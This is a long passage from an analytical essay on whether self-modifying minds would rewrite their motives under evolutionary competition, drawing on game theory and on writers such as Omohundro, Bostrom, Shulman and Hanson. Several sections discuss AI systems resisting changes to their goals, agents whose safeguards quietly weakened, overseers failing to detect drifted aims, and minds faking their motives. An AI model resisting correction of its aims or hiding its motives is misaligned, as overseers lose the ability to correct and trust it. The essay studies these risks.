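The argument's fourth premise is that enough minds would change their own motives and keep the changes. No software agent has yet done this deliberately, and several writers on AI think capable agents would usually avoid it. A mind can only judge a proposed change by the aims it has now, and a version of itself with different aims would probably serve its current aims less well. If these writers are right, minds able to rewrite themselves might use that ability to preserve their ancestral motivations.

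### Why a mind would protect its aims

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost every advanced AI system would protect its utility function from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. His reasoning does not depend on the system's particular goals, so it should also apply to uploads and heavily altered humans.

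Let U be what a mind wants now, and W some other set of wants it could adopt. Let V(W) be the amount of U that the mind expects to achieve if it adopts W. Suppose that the mind would be equally capable either way, and that nobody else would react to the change. Then for every W

V(U) ≥ V(W)

because a mind that chooses its later actions to achieve U will achieve at least as much of it as one that chooses them for another purpose. The mind never gains by changing its aims, and it loses whenever the new aims would lead it to do something worse by the standard of U.

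Suppose a woman wants two children and time to paint, and a doctor offers her a pill that would make her want ten children and forget about painting. The pill would raise her fitness, and she knows she would be content afterwards. But she will probably refuse it, because she still wants to paint when she makes the decision.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that most utility functions should be stable, provided that the AI can correctly predict the results of changing itself. They gave the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to.

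The mind must also judge possible futures by its present aims. If it judged each future by the aims it would have by then, it could give itself an easily satisfied aim, such as sitting still, and expect a perfect score. If it overlooked how its actions affected its aims, it might change them by accident.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to show that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational, because it no longer has the goal once it has abandoned it, and so never fails to take the means to its ends. They may be right about rationality, but the premise concerns what minds would do. A mind that chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals will usually choose to keep those goals, whether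 or not rationality requires it.

### Changes that present aims approve of

A mind's wants affect how well it works as well as what it chooses, but the inequality accounts only for their effect on choices. An upload that removed its own boredom or made itself more patient might achieve more of everything else it wanted. Boredom and impatience are ancestral motivations too, so a mind could discard several such motivations while protecting the aims it cared about most. Assadi suggests that competition among digital minds could favour more focus, more commitment to work, more joy in it or more fear of doing it badly.

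A mind's wants also affect how others treat it. One of Omohundro's exceptions to his rule is a mind that gives itself a real desire for revenge to make its threats believable. Bostrom thought advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by using technology to scan minds and control motives. An upload might accept such a change to its motives in return for protection.

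Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described a reason for even an entirely selfish mind to change its successors' motives. Suppose that emulation A cares only about its own future selves and creates two copies, B and C. A cares equally about both, but each copy cares only about its own future, so the two could become rivals. A's wishes are best satisfied if B and C also care equally about both, so A has a reason to edit them.

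Human desires also conflict, unlike those of the mind in the inequality. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), a transcript on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro imagined a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers and must decide how to weigh them. He expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals, and explained that a utility function can encode the weights. A human who did the same would have to choose the weights, and a desire given very little weight would hardly affect behaviour any more.

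Stewart thought such conflicts were already common. People eat more fatty food than they know is good for them, and put off the study that would help their careers. He regarded the large self-help literature as evidence that people want to change their motives and mostly cannot. These people would have little reason to refuse an edit that worked, because it would serve the aims they endorse on reflection. But he observed that people tend to see their motives as part of who they are, which might make them more reluctant to accept one.

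The LessWrong contributor erratio compared Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, with a depressed person who refuses a cure. Gandhi's refusal seems wise and the depressed person's seems mistaken, although both judge the offer by what they want now. Friends and doctors might therefore persuade people to accept changes they would not have chosen alone.

These are reasons to expect many edits, but few would make people want more descendants. Someone who stopped craving fatty food might live longer without having more children. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) expected some minds to learn to modify their reward mechanisms, and thought that humans had already begun to do so. He also warned that a mind without a fixed purpose could become nihilistic, and that success under competition requires a consistent desire to survive. So a mind that could change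 any of its desires might become less fit than one that could change none.

### Many small steps

A mind that would refuse a large change might accept the same change in small steps. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very peaceful. Suppose that every version of Gandhi is willing to lose up to five more points of reluctance. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth has 95 per cent of the original reluctance, and he is willing to go down to 90. After twenty rounds of this, he has no reluctance left.

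Each pill is worth taking by the standard Gandhi holds when he takes it, but every pill changes that standard. He could limit the damage by committing himself in advance, for example by giving a friend his most valuable possessions and telling the friend to destroy them if he took more than five pills. A mind that foresaw the problem could take the five million dollars and remain almost as peaceful as before.

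Experiments suggest that people resist change less when it is gradual. Hartson and Sherman (2012) found that people are more likely to go along with immoral behaviour if it escalates gradually. They suggested that the early steps create a commitment and make the later ones seem similar to what people have already accepted. The experiments tested what people will tolerate, so they are only indirect evidence that anyone's basic motives would shift in this way.

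Aims could also change by accident. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without any being catastrophic. If each change had one chance in a million of altering its aims, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. During ordinary work, the agents that Shao and colleagues tested became less likely to refuse harmful requests, although nobody had intended this. But accidental changes could go in any direction, so most would probably not raise fitness.

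### Why a few willing minds may be enough

Selection could favour minds that pursue fitness even if most minds refused to change. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure if doing so increased their fitness. He saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

Fast copying would let a rare type spread quickly. Suppose one mind in a billion belongs to the willing type, and this type leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. The type would need about 2,080 generations to make up half the population. That is about 52,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than six years if a generation lasted a day, as it might for uploads.

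Minds willing to change their motives could also appear later. Bostrom thought uploads could prevent copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But new abilities, or modules from different minds, might combine in unpredicted ways. Individuals might also change as they grew up or encountered new ideas. Preventing all such changes might require a completely static society that banned experiments and enhancement.

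The people Bostrom had in mind, like the workers Hanson's lenders would finance, might not need to edit themselves. Self-modification would make a difference if it could produce fitter motives than any human already has.

Goal preservation would support the fourth premise once a mind had changed. A mind that wanted only descendants would refuse an edit that made it want leisure, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. It would accept an edit to any other motive if that produced more descendants. People with conflicting desires have more reasons to alter what they ultimately want, so changes of aim might mostly go towards wanting only descendants. Bostrom noted that if minds with interests beyond fitness occasionally turned into fitness-maximisers, or had offspring who did, the original values would decline unless an equally large flow went the other way.

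### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman argued that competition among emulations would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Like the employer in Sotala's example, such a group could save an emulation while it was fresh, but it would run a new copy for every short task and then delete that copy. Shulman thought that this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would prefer to escape rather than be deleted.

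A superorganism could also improve its members faster. It could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could test changes to the emulation software that mimicked drugs or brain surgery in the same way. Most of these changes would probably impair the copies or make them mentally ill, so a group would need to be willing to delete many copies to find the few changes that helped.

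Even a modest advantage could then be decisive. If emulations were cheap to copy, employers would make more until wages barely covered the cost of running one. A more productive lineage could outbid the others for computers, and rivals that depended on wages could no longer pay for the computers they needed to run.

Shulman thought that superorganisms could start with motives some people already have. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somebody with this view might not mind deletion if a very similar copy continued. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Once such people had uploaded, they could use the same experiments to strengthen their copies' willingness to be deleted.

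Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that copies could achieve most of these gains through contracts. A person could agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for computing. This would favour people who accept such terms calmly, but it would require much less selection than producing complete devotion to a group. In the scenario Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, most emulations are temporary copies made for a short task, yet they remain recognisably human.

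Hanson also thought that keeping values shared would make copies less capable. Copies that take different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them back together. If a group kept returning to a single saved state, it would lose what its members had learned, and the copy that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. He added that evolution has already adapted humans to loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. If he is right, selection might favour somewhat larger groups of loyal copies without favouring a complete change of motives.

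### The price of faithful successors

A mind could try to keep its aims and still compete by strategy-stealing, which means doing whatever a fitter mind would do and later using the resources it gains for its own aims. But this works only if its successors share those aims, and it may have to use resources to make sure they do. Minds that care less about their successors' aims would save those resources, so selection might favour them.

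A mind that wanted the future to contain as much music as possible would have to check that each new design still cared about music, and might hesitate to send copies far away. A mind that was happy for its successors to flourish whatever they wanted could copy itself freely and experiment with unfamiliar designs. Countries have faced a similar risk with colonies, many of which broke away. Some of these became very influential, but that benefited the founding country only if it cared about having successors of any kind.

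Suppose every mind has enough resources to make two copies per generation. A careful lineage uses 5 per cent of its resources to check its copies, so it makes 1.9 copies per mind, and all of them keep its aims. A careless lineage makes two, but one copy in ten acquires different aims. After 100 generations, the careless lineage is about 170 times as large as the careful one, but the careful lineage has more than 200 times as many members with the original aims. A mind that cares about its aims should therefore check its copies whenever checking uses a smaller share of its resources than the share of copies that would otherwise acquire different aims. Selection still favours the careless lineage, whose members end up with many different aims.

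The example assumes that the copies with new aims multiply as fast as the others. If many of them preferred leisure, the careless lineage would lose some of its lead. If even a few had fitter motives, they would come to dominate the lineage and its lead would grow.

Selection would probably not favour total indifference, because a mind that makes successors quite unlike itself does not reliably pass on its traits, including its indifference. The best level of fidelity may therefore lie somewhere between perfect copying and none, and would vary with conditions. Careless expansion is most advantageous when there is unclaimed territory or a new kind of design to exploit, and unfamiliar designs are also the hardest to check. When all resources are in use, a lineage can grow only at others' expense, so it has less to gain by rushing.

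Human behaviour offers some support for this argument. Some people give money to charity while they are young because they fear losing the desire to give, and some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. These precautions can make it harder to gain wealth or knowledge. The countries that control their citizens' opinions most strictly are also not the most powerful ones today. But humans cannot inspect one another's minds or restore an earlier version of themselves. Minds that could do both might be able to check their successors much more easily.

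### Whether aims can stay fixed

Checking exact copies would use almost no resources. Suppose that a mind takes up 10^15 bits, that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, and that eleven computers each hold a copy. Once a year, the computers compare their copies and set every bit to the majority value. The chance that even one bit ends up wrong within a trillion years is less than one in a million. This calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, so it does not cover sabotage or a disaster that affects all eleven.

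Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything humans can) would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly far into the future. They also think people could build institutions out of such AI that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

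A mind's aims are harder to keep fixed while it learns. A mind that stored its aims separately from its knowledge could protect them and change everything else. But Hanson doubts that people can separate values so easily from the rest of a large mind. Current language models have no separate store of aims, because training shapes both their aims and their knowledge in the same weights.

*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes a method that does not require this separation. People would store copies of an original AI in several places and reload it from time to time to check whether its successors still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to asking the framers of the US Constitution what they meant instead of leaving the question to judges. It also points out that death has always limited how long any set of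 values could last, and that digital minds need not die. Assadi adds that if an AI's goals did drift, restoring an earlier version might undo the change.

Bostrom proposed a similar arrangement for individual minds, which he called a safety pact. Before a mind modifies itself, it gives agents it trusts the power to reverse the change if they believe its earlier self would not have approved. An upload could give this power to a copy of itself for a limited period. A safety pact could also prevent the slide in the Gandhi example, because the original Gandhi would judge every pill by the same standard.

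A pact works only if the overseer can recognise a change of aims. Shao and colleagues' agents became better at useful work while their safeguards weakened, so an overseer that looked only at performance would have approved the changes. An old version of a mind, acting as overseer, might fail to understand a much more capable successor. If it learned enough to understand the successor, its own aims might drift.

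Careful review also takes time, and minds facing competition might not have enough. Shulman thought that a small gain in productivity could let a group of emulations expand enormously, while falling behind could leave it unable to support itself. Minds in that position might have to adopt changes that made them more productive even at some risk of insanity or altered values. This is compatible with his later work on lock-in, since minds that could keep their aims fixed might still lose to rivals that took the risk. A day's review would hardly matter if rivals changed once a year, but the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new version about every four hours, so a rival like that could go through six versions in that day.

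## Whether fast-adapting minds would settle into an equilibrium

Minds that could switch at once to whatever behaviour worked best might still never reach evolutionary equilibrium, because each switch changes what works best for everyone else.

### Switching at once without settling

In a large population whose members play rock-paper-scissors against one another at random, the best reply when everyone plays rock is paper. If they all switch to paper at once, the best reply becomes scissors, and then rock again. The only equilibrium is an equal mix of the three, and the population never reaches it. Minds that switched every second instead of every day would go through the same cycle 86,400 times as fast.

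Real minds would probably not all switch together. In the best-response dynamic, a standard model of gradual change, a small fraction of the population switches to the current best reply at each moment. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the equation as

dx/dt = BR(x) − x

where x lists the share of the population using each strategy, and BR(x) is the best reply to that mix. The population moves straight towards one strategy until another becomes the best reply, and then changes direction.

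Whether this process settles depends on the payoffs. According to *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012), the population converges on equal thirds if winning adds at least as much to a player's payoff as losing takes away. If losing takes away more, the population ends up cycling around a fixed path called the Shapley triangle, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who found a cycle of this kind in 1964.

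Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −2. On the triangle, the population turns from rock towards paper when four-sevenths play rock, two-sevenths play scissors and one-seventh play paper. It turns towards scissors when four-sevenths play paper, and so on. A full circuit takes about 2.1 days if each member reconsiders once a day on average, and about 2.1 hours if each reconsiders once an hour. The swings are equally large in both cases.

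Fast adaptation can even create a cycle. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2019) examines a version of the game in which a fixed share of the population switches to the best reply each round. When a win gains as much as a loss takes away, a population that would settle if it changed gradually instead ends up in a cycle lasting 3, 6, 9 or more rounds. The smaller the share that switches, the closer these cycles stay to an equal split between rock, paper and scissors. Perfect optimisation can have a similar effect. In one game in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a population keeps cycling if its members always choose the best reply, but settles down if they sometimes choose a worse option.

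Shapley's result contradicted the common belief that players who learn from experience will end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that the best-response dynamic has the same stable cycles as the replicator dynamic, a standard model of selection in which strategies that do better than average spread. Replacing slow selection with quick, deliberate choice would therefore not remove a stable cycle.

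Players can do better by cycling than at equilibrium. In the example above, the average payoff on the triangle is always slightly better than at equal thirds, because a lopsided population has more draws. Biggar and Papadimitriou also cite a family of three-player games in which players can do far better on a cycle than at the equilibrium.

### When rivals are the environment

Biologists say that species are in a Red Queen race when they must keep evolving because their rivals, predators and parasites do. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Self-modifying minds might be in the same position, since their success would depend largely on the behaviour of other self-modifying minds.

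The moving-optimum model shows how much this could matter. In this model, lag is k/s, where k is how far the optimum moves per generation and s is the fraction of the gap that the population closes. Suppose that the optimum moves only because rivals adapt, and that all minds except one group start adapting ten times as fast. For the faster minds, k and s both rise tenfold, so their lag stays the same. For the remaining group, k rises tenfold but s does not change, so its lag grows tenfold. In the earlier example, a lag of 2 standard deviations lowered fitness by about 4 per cent per generation, and a lag of 20 would lower it by about 98 per cent.

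When minds do not affect how fast conditions change, each further increase in their speed of adaptation helps less than the one before. Under Red Queen conditions, where rivals keep adapting to one another, a mind has to match its rivals' speed, however high that becomes. Fast minds could therefore keep a lasting fitness advantage over slow ones without reaching an equilibrium among themselves. This is an extreme case, because physics and the supply of energy do not adapt to anyone.

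*Digital Red Queen* (2026) describes a small arms race in Core War, a game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. Starting from one program, a language model evolved a second that defeated it, then continued evolving new programs to defeat their predecessors. The programs converged towards a single general-purpose behaviour rather than cycling. The experiment favoured this outcome, because a program that has to beat many earlier opponents cannot rely on a trick that works against only one. Core War also has programs that do reasonably well against almost anything, whereas rock-paper-scissors has no such strategy. It is unknown which of the two games competition between minds would resemble.

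### Why competition might settle down

Advantageous practices now have little time to spread to everyone before new technology makes them obsolete. Assadi compares this to the complaint that generals always fight the last war. If technology stopped changing, the most advantageous practices would have time to spread, and one set might stay dominant indefinitely. Farming spread this way over thousands of years, until nearly everyone was a farmer. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory.

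Poverty could make selection stricter. Bostrom observes that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. With fast copying, the population could outgrow the economy. If an economy of uploads doubled every month, far faster than any economy has ever grown, while the number of uploads doubled every week, income per upload would halve about every nine days. Uploads that started with a thousand times the income they needed to keep running would reach subsistence in about three months.

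Bostrom thinks a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt. Expanding into space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow them.

The economist Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about humans in 1798, but incomes have mostly risen since then. Bostrom attributes this rise to slow human reproduction and people's modest interest in having children, neither of which would restrain uploads willing to copy themselves. If incomes fell to subsistence, a mind that spent part of its income on anything that did not help it earn or multiply might be unable to pay for its own computing.

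However, strict selection does not necessarily make everyone alike. Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), offers plankton as a counterexample. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others benefit from evolving to counter it. A limited energy supply also makes it hard for one species to be good at everything, and each new species creates openings for others.

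A halt in technology would remove only one source of change. Competing strategies can cycle forever without any new invention, as in rock-paper-scissors, so competition between minds would settle down only if the way they affected one another also allowed it.

### More than one possible equilibrium

Even if competition did settle down, the result could depend on where it started. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) uses a simple game that illustrates this. Two players each choose between A and B. They earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If x is the share of the population that uses A, an A-player earns 2x on average and a B-player earns 1 − x, so A does better only when x is above one-third. A population in which 30 per cent use A will therefore end up using only B, and sooner if it adapts faster,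 although everyone would earn twice as much if all used A.

If copies of one mind made up 40 per cent of the population, they could reverse this by adopting A together, since everyone else would then do best to adopt it too. The equilibrium might then depend on which mind had copied itself most before the population settled.

Distance could also lead colonies at different stars to settle on different practices. Millidge notes that a mind at one star could exchange thoughts with a copy at another only once every few years. Each would spend most of its time responding to its neighbours.

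In a note added to his post *On Evolved Values* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them behaviour that maximises reproduction might also serve other values. But he thought that it might be hard to maintain the conditions for such an equilibrium over long periods, and that the equilibrium might drift away from those values.

### Whether minds would want descendants directly

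Hanson argues in his post that selection roughly favours creatures that do whatever gives them more descendants in the long run. If such a creature has beliefs and values, they must lead to about the same actions as accurate beliefs and a desire for many descendants would, at least in the conditions where it evolved. Humans manage this with a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand. Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know in abstract terms that they simply value having more descendants, because a single abstract aim would make it easier to work out what to do in varied and changing environments.

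Hanson expects this under any social order that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour people who please the mob, but only as a means to more descendants. Under a democratic world government or an autocrat, it will favour people who win the government's support for the same reason. He does not think it would make much difference if whole communities or work teams reproduced as units.

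The desire that lasted would be for the long-run growth of the lineage rather than for as many children as possible. Hanson mentions that such a desire might treat risks shared by all of a mind's descendants differently from risks that affect them separately. The difference matters because, in Lo and Zhao's example of seeds, one frosty spring ends the lineage if all the seeds sprout early.

Hanson's reason applies best to a world that has not reached equilibrium, because a general aim is most useful in situations that a mind's ancestors never met. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* makes the related point that motives of any kind guide people even in completely new situations, whereas a strategy only describes behaviour. But a lasting equilibrium would present few new situations, so a mind with fixed desires that produced the best behaviour would do as well as one that worked out the same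 behaviour from an abstract aim, and it would need less computation.

### When others can see a mind's motives

So far, motives have affected fitness only through the behaviour they produce, but others may also treat a mind differently if they can see its motives. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari studied this possibility in 1992, using what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. As *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) explains, this approach assumes that individuals act on their preferences, that their actions determine their fitness, and that the preferences of the fittest spread. In Güth and Yaari's game, the players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

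A version of the Hawk-Dove game from Alger and Weibull's survey shows how a motive other than fitness can spread. Two Hawks lose 1 each, two Doves earn 2 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns 4 and the Dove earns nothing. At first, everyone is a maximiser, who chooses whatever earns the most. When two maximisers meet, each plays Hawk with a probability of two-thirds. Both choices then earn 2/3 on average, so neither player can do better by changing.

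Now add a few fanatics, who want to play Hawk whatever happens, and suppose that everyone can see this. A maximiser who meets a fanatic can fight and lose 1, or back down and lose nothing, so it backs down. The fanatic earns 4, which is six times what maximisers earn from one another. Fanatics therefore spread, but as they become common they increasingly meet and fight. If their share of the population is m, the average payoffs are

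fanatics: 4(1 − m) − m

maximisers: (2/3)(1 − m)

The two types' payoffs are equal when m is 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Both then earn 2/13, less than a quarter of what maximisers earned before the fanatics arrived. If nobody could see motives, a lone fanatic would meet opponents who played Hawk two-thirds of the time, and it would earn 2/3 like everyone else.

This mix can last only if no other motives are available. Suppose a few minds share peacefully with their own kind and otherwise behave like maximisers. They earn 2 from one another and do as well as maximisers against everyone else, so they spread. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved this more generally in *Evolution of Preferences*. When players can see each other's motives and any motive is possible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if everyone used it. When players cannot see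 each other's motives, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the payoffs that determine fitness.

When players can see each other's motives, evolution can favour either kindness or spite. In Alger and Weibull's model, two players each choose how hard to work, and a number c measures how much one player's effort raises the return on the other's. The stable motive gives a weight of 1 − c/2 to the player's own payoff and c/2 to the other player's. If c is 0.5, the other's payoff gets a weight of 0.25. This kindness benefits the player because working harder for the other's sake leads the other to work harder too. If c is −0.5, each player's effort lowers the return on the other's, the weight is −0.25, and the stable motive is spiteful.

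These results weaken Hanson's prediction. If members of a mob can distinguish sincere loyalty from calculated loyalty and reward only the sincere kind, selection would favour people who really care about the mob's norms over people who follow them to have more descendants. A self-modifying mind that wanted only descendants might see this and replace its aim. But others would have reason to trust the new motive only if the mind could not change back after receiving the benefits.

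Self-interest can also lose when motives are hidden, if minds of the same type often meet. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns nothing. If a few defectors appear among cooperators and meet other defectors in a share σ of their encounters, they earn σ + 4(1 − σ) on average. Cooperation is stable when σ is above two-thirds, because defectors then earn less than the 2 that cooperators earn with each other. Uploads that worked mostly with their own copies might meet this condition. This case still fits Hanson's prediction, because a mind that wanted its lineage to grow would cooperate with its copies anyway.

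One weakness of the results about visible motives is that minds might fake their motives. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) therefore treats the abilities to deceive others and to detect deception as traits that evolve along with preferences. An earlier paper, *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000), models trustworthiness evolving together with the ability to recognise it. In the model, the population circles its resting point without ever settling there. One likely reason is that people stop checking when nearly everyone is trustworthy, which lets cheats return and makes checking worthwhile again.

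Digital minds might find it harder than humans to hide their motives, since others could read their code or internal states. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), which studies games between members of different groups, concludes that purely self-interested motives may not prevail unless preferences are completely unobservable. If inspection became routine, the motives that lasted might therefore be quite unlike a direct desire for descendants.

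### Consciousness, play and cooperation

Competition might also remove much of what people value in minds. In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, uploads hand over their thinking to specialised modules. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload that insisted on doing everything itself would be doing so as a hobby, like someone who grows their own vegetables.

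Bostrom suggests that human-like minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Minds built from copied and recombined modules might end up highly intelligent but unconscious. A society of such minds could have enormous wealth and advanced technology, but nobody to benefit from them. This scenario depends on two uncertain assumptions, that human-like minds would be outcompeted and that the systems replacing them would not be conscious. Bostrom acknowledges that human-like minds might survive if modules worked well only when made for one another.

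In Bostrom's second scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except intense, repetitive work. Humour, games, art and friendship were useful in past conditions, but he sees no good reason to be confident that they will stay useful. If they stop being useful, minds that spend time on them will lose to minds that don't.

Play and art might survive as displays that take too many resources to fake. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy because a sick bird could not grow one, and a talent for music or jokes may likewise show qualities that are hard to observe directly. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve them. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Minds might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, just as lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. For example, an auditor could inspect a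 mind directly and certify what it found. The displays that survived also might not be worth having. Bostrom cites the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, whose chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

Millidge is more hopeful, because human kindness and friendship evolved under severe competition. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone, and anger at cheats helps keep the group together. In his account, many human values are simple rules that help people cooperate without working out the consequences each time. He expects such values to evolve when agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and can gain by working together.

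Repeated meetings can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that at each meeting, two partners earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while one who cheats a cooperator earns 4. After each meeting they have a probability d of meeting again, and each permanently stops cooperating with a partner who cheats. Steady cooperation then earns an expected total of 2/(1 − d), while cheating from the first meeting earns 4 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when d is two-thirds or more. Digital minds that did not die and never forgot a betrayal could easily meet these conditions.

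However, they might cooperate without anything like human values. Millidge suggests that minds able to read one another's thoughts would need no instincts for detecting and punishing cheats, and that sufficiently capable minds could calculate when to cheat instead of following rules. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of the same talk on Millidge's website, describes minds cooperating so closely that they merge into much larger ones. Some parts of such a mind might start to reproduce for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer. Selection could therefore continue inside the merged mind even without outside rivals.

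Cooperation may also be limited to those with something to offer. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, expects cooperation among powerful agents to persist because it helps them succeed. But in *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) says it is unclear whether compassion for the powerless, such as animals, would survive. Unmodified minds could fall far enough behind to be among the powerless, unless they found a way to keep up without changing their motives.

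## Whether unmodified minds could adopt the winning strategy

The argument's fifth premise is that unmodified minds cannot get the benefits of self-modification another way. They might be able to do so by strategy-stealing, because minds with different aims can use the same methods. A mind that wants leisure and a mind that wants a million copies of itself both need energy and computers, and could gather them in the same way.

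### Copying a rival's methods

The term strategy-stealing comes from the mathematics of games. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra mark is never a disadvantage, so the first player would always win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

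Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, applied the idea to the long-run future in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined that an AI with aims hostile to ours controls 1 per cent of all resources and humans control the rest. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divided the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the 100 players differ only in how they will use what they gain. By symmetry, each should expect to end up with a hundredth of the total, so humans should expect to keep 99 per cent.

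The assumption is that whatever the AI could do to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with equal resources could do something similar. Such a group does not need to know what it ultimately wants, as long as it gathers things useful for almost any purpose, such as money, energy and computers.

If the same holds for self-modifying minds, a difference in motives need not create a fitness gap. Unmodified minds would keep their initial share of resources but not gain a larger one, so people who started with nothing would still have nothing. Small owners might also have to pool their resources, because a family cannot copy a strategy that takes a million computers.

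### An owner with fast-adapting agents

A farmer who grows food for her own family does the work, decides what it is for and cares about the people who eat it. Different people can fill these roles. If she hires a nurse to sit with a sick child, the nurse does the work, the farmer's values determine its purpose, and the child is the one she cares about.

Suppose a woman keeps all her ancestral desires and owns 1,000 computers. They run agents that rewrite themselves whenever they find an improvement, and these agents double her holdings every year. A rival mind that has edited itself to want only growth starts with the same number of computers and also doubles its holdings every year. At the end of each year, the woman sells ten computers to pay for her house, her children and her garden. After ten years the rival has 1,024,000 computers and she has 1,013,770, about 1 per cent fewer. The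 difference never gets much larger, because her spending becomes a tiny fraction of her wealth. In the long run the two grow at the same rate, so the fitness gap is zero.

Her own work would be almost worthless by then, since the agents could do nearly everything she can, faster and for less. If she had depended on wages, she would have been outcompeted. Unmodified values can therefore remain competitive even when unmodified labour is not.

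An unmodified person's agents would vastly outnumber her, so the self-modifiers would win by number of minds. But the resources serving each side's aims would be nearly equal, and this comparison matters more for Bostrom's worry about how the winners would use resources.

The result depends on her spending staying fixed as her wealth grows. If she spent 5 per cent of her wealth every year, she would fall steadily behind. Any other disadvantage of being unmodified would also create a lasting fitness gap if it took a constant share of output, but would soon stop mattering if it stayed the same size. She also needs others to respect her property and her agents to remain loyal.

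### Desires that an agent cannot satisfy for someone else

One way to tell whether the woman can delegate a desire is to ask if she would be content for somebody else to fulfil it out of her sight. She probably would be if she wants her children to be safe, but she would not be if she wants to bring them up herself. Strategy-stealing works best for aims about how the world eventually turns out, but many ancestral motivations are about the present, or about what a person does and experiences.

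An impatient owner, for example, will accumulate less wealth, however capable her agents are, because they cannot reinvest money they spend on her today.

An upload that hated the idea of being copied or deleted could remain a single mind and employ agents that copied themselves freely and did not mind deletion. Doing so need not reduce its wealth, although it would have no more descendants than before. But if the upload objected to copying or deleting any mind, it would have to impose the same rule on its agents and would lose the gains that Shulman expected from short-lived copies.

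The desire to decide things personally could be the greatest disadvantage. If the woman's agents work 1,000 times as fast as she does but 1 per cent of the work has to wait for her, the business runs only about 91 times as fast as she could run it alone, because her part takes up about nine-tenths of the time. If she kept only one ten-thousandth of the work, it would run about 909 times as fast. A rival that never waited for a human would still be faster for as long as she insisted on taking part.

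Status is a mixed case, because an owner can enjoy the rank that wealth brings, but someone who wants admiration for their own skill has to use that skill themselves. Doing so need not take many resources. People still play chess against one another, although computers have long beaten the best human players.

### What it costs to supervise a cleverer agent

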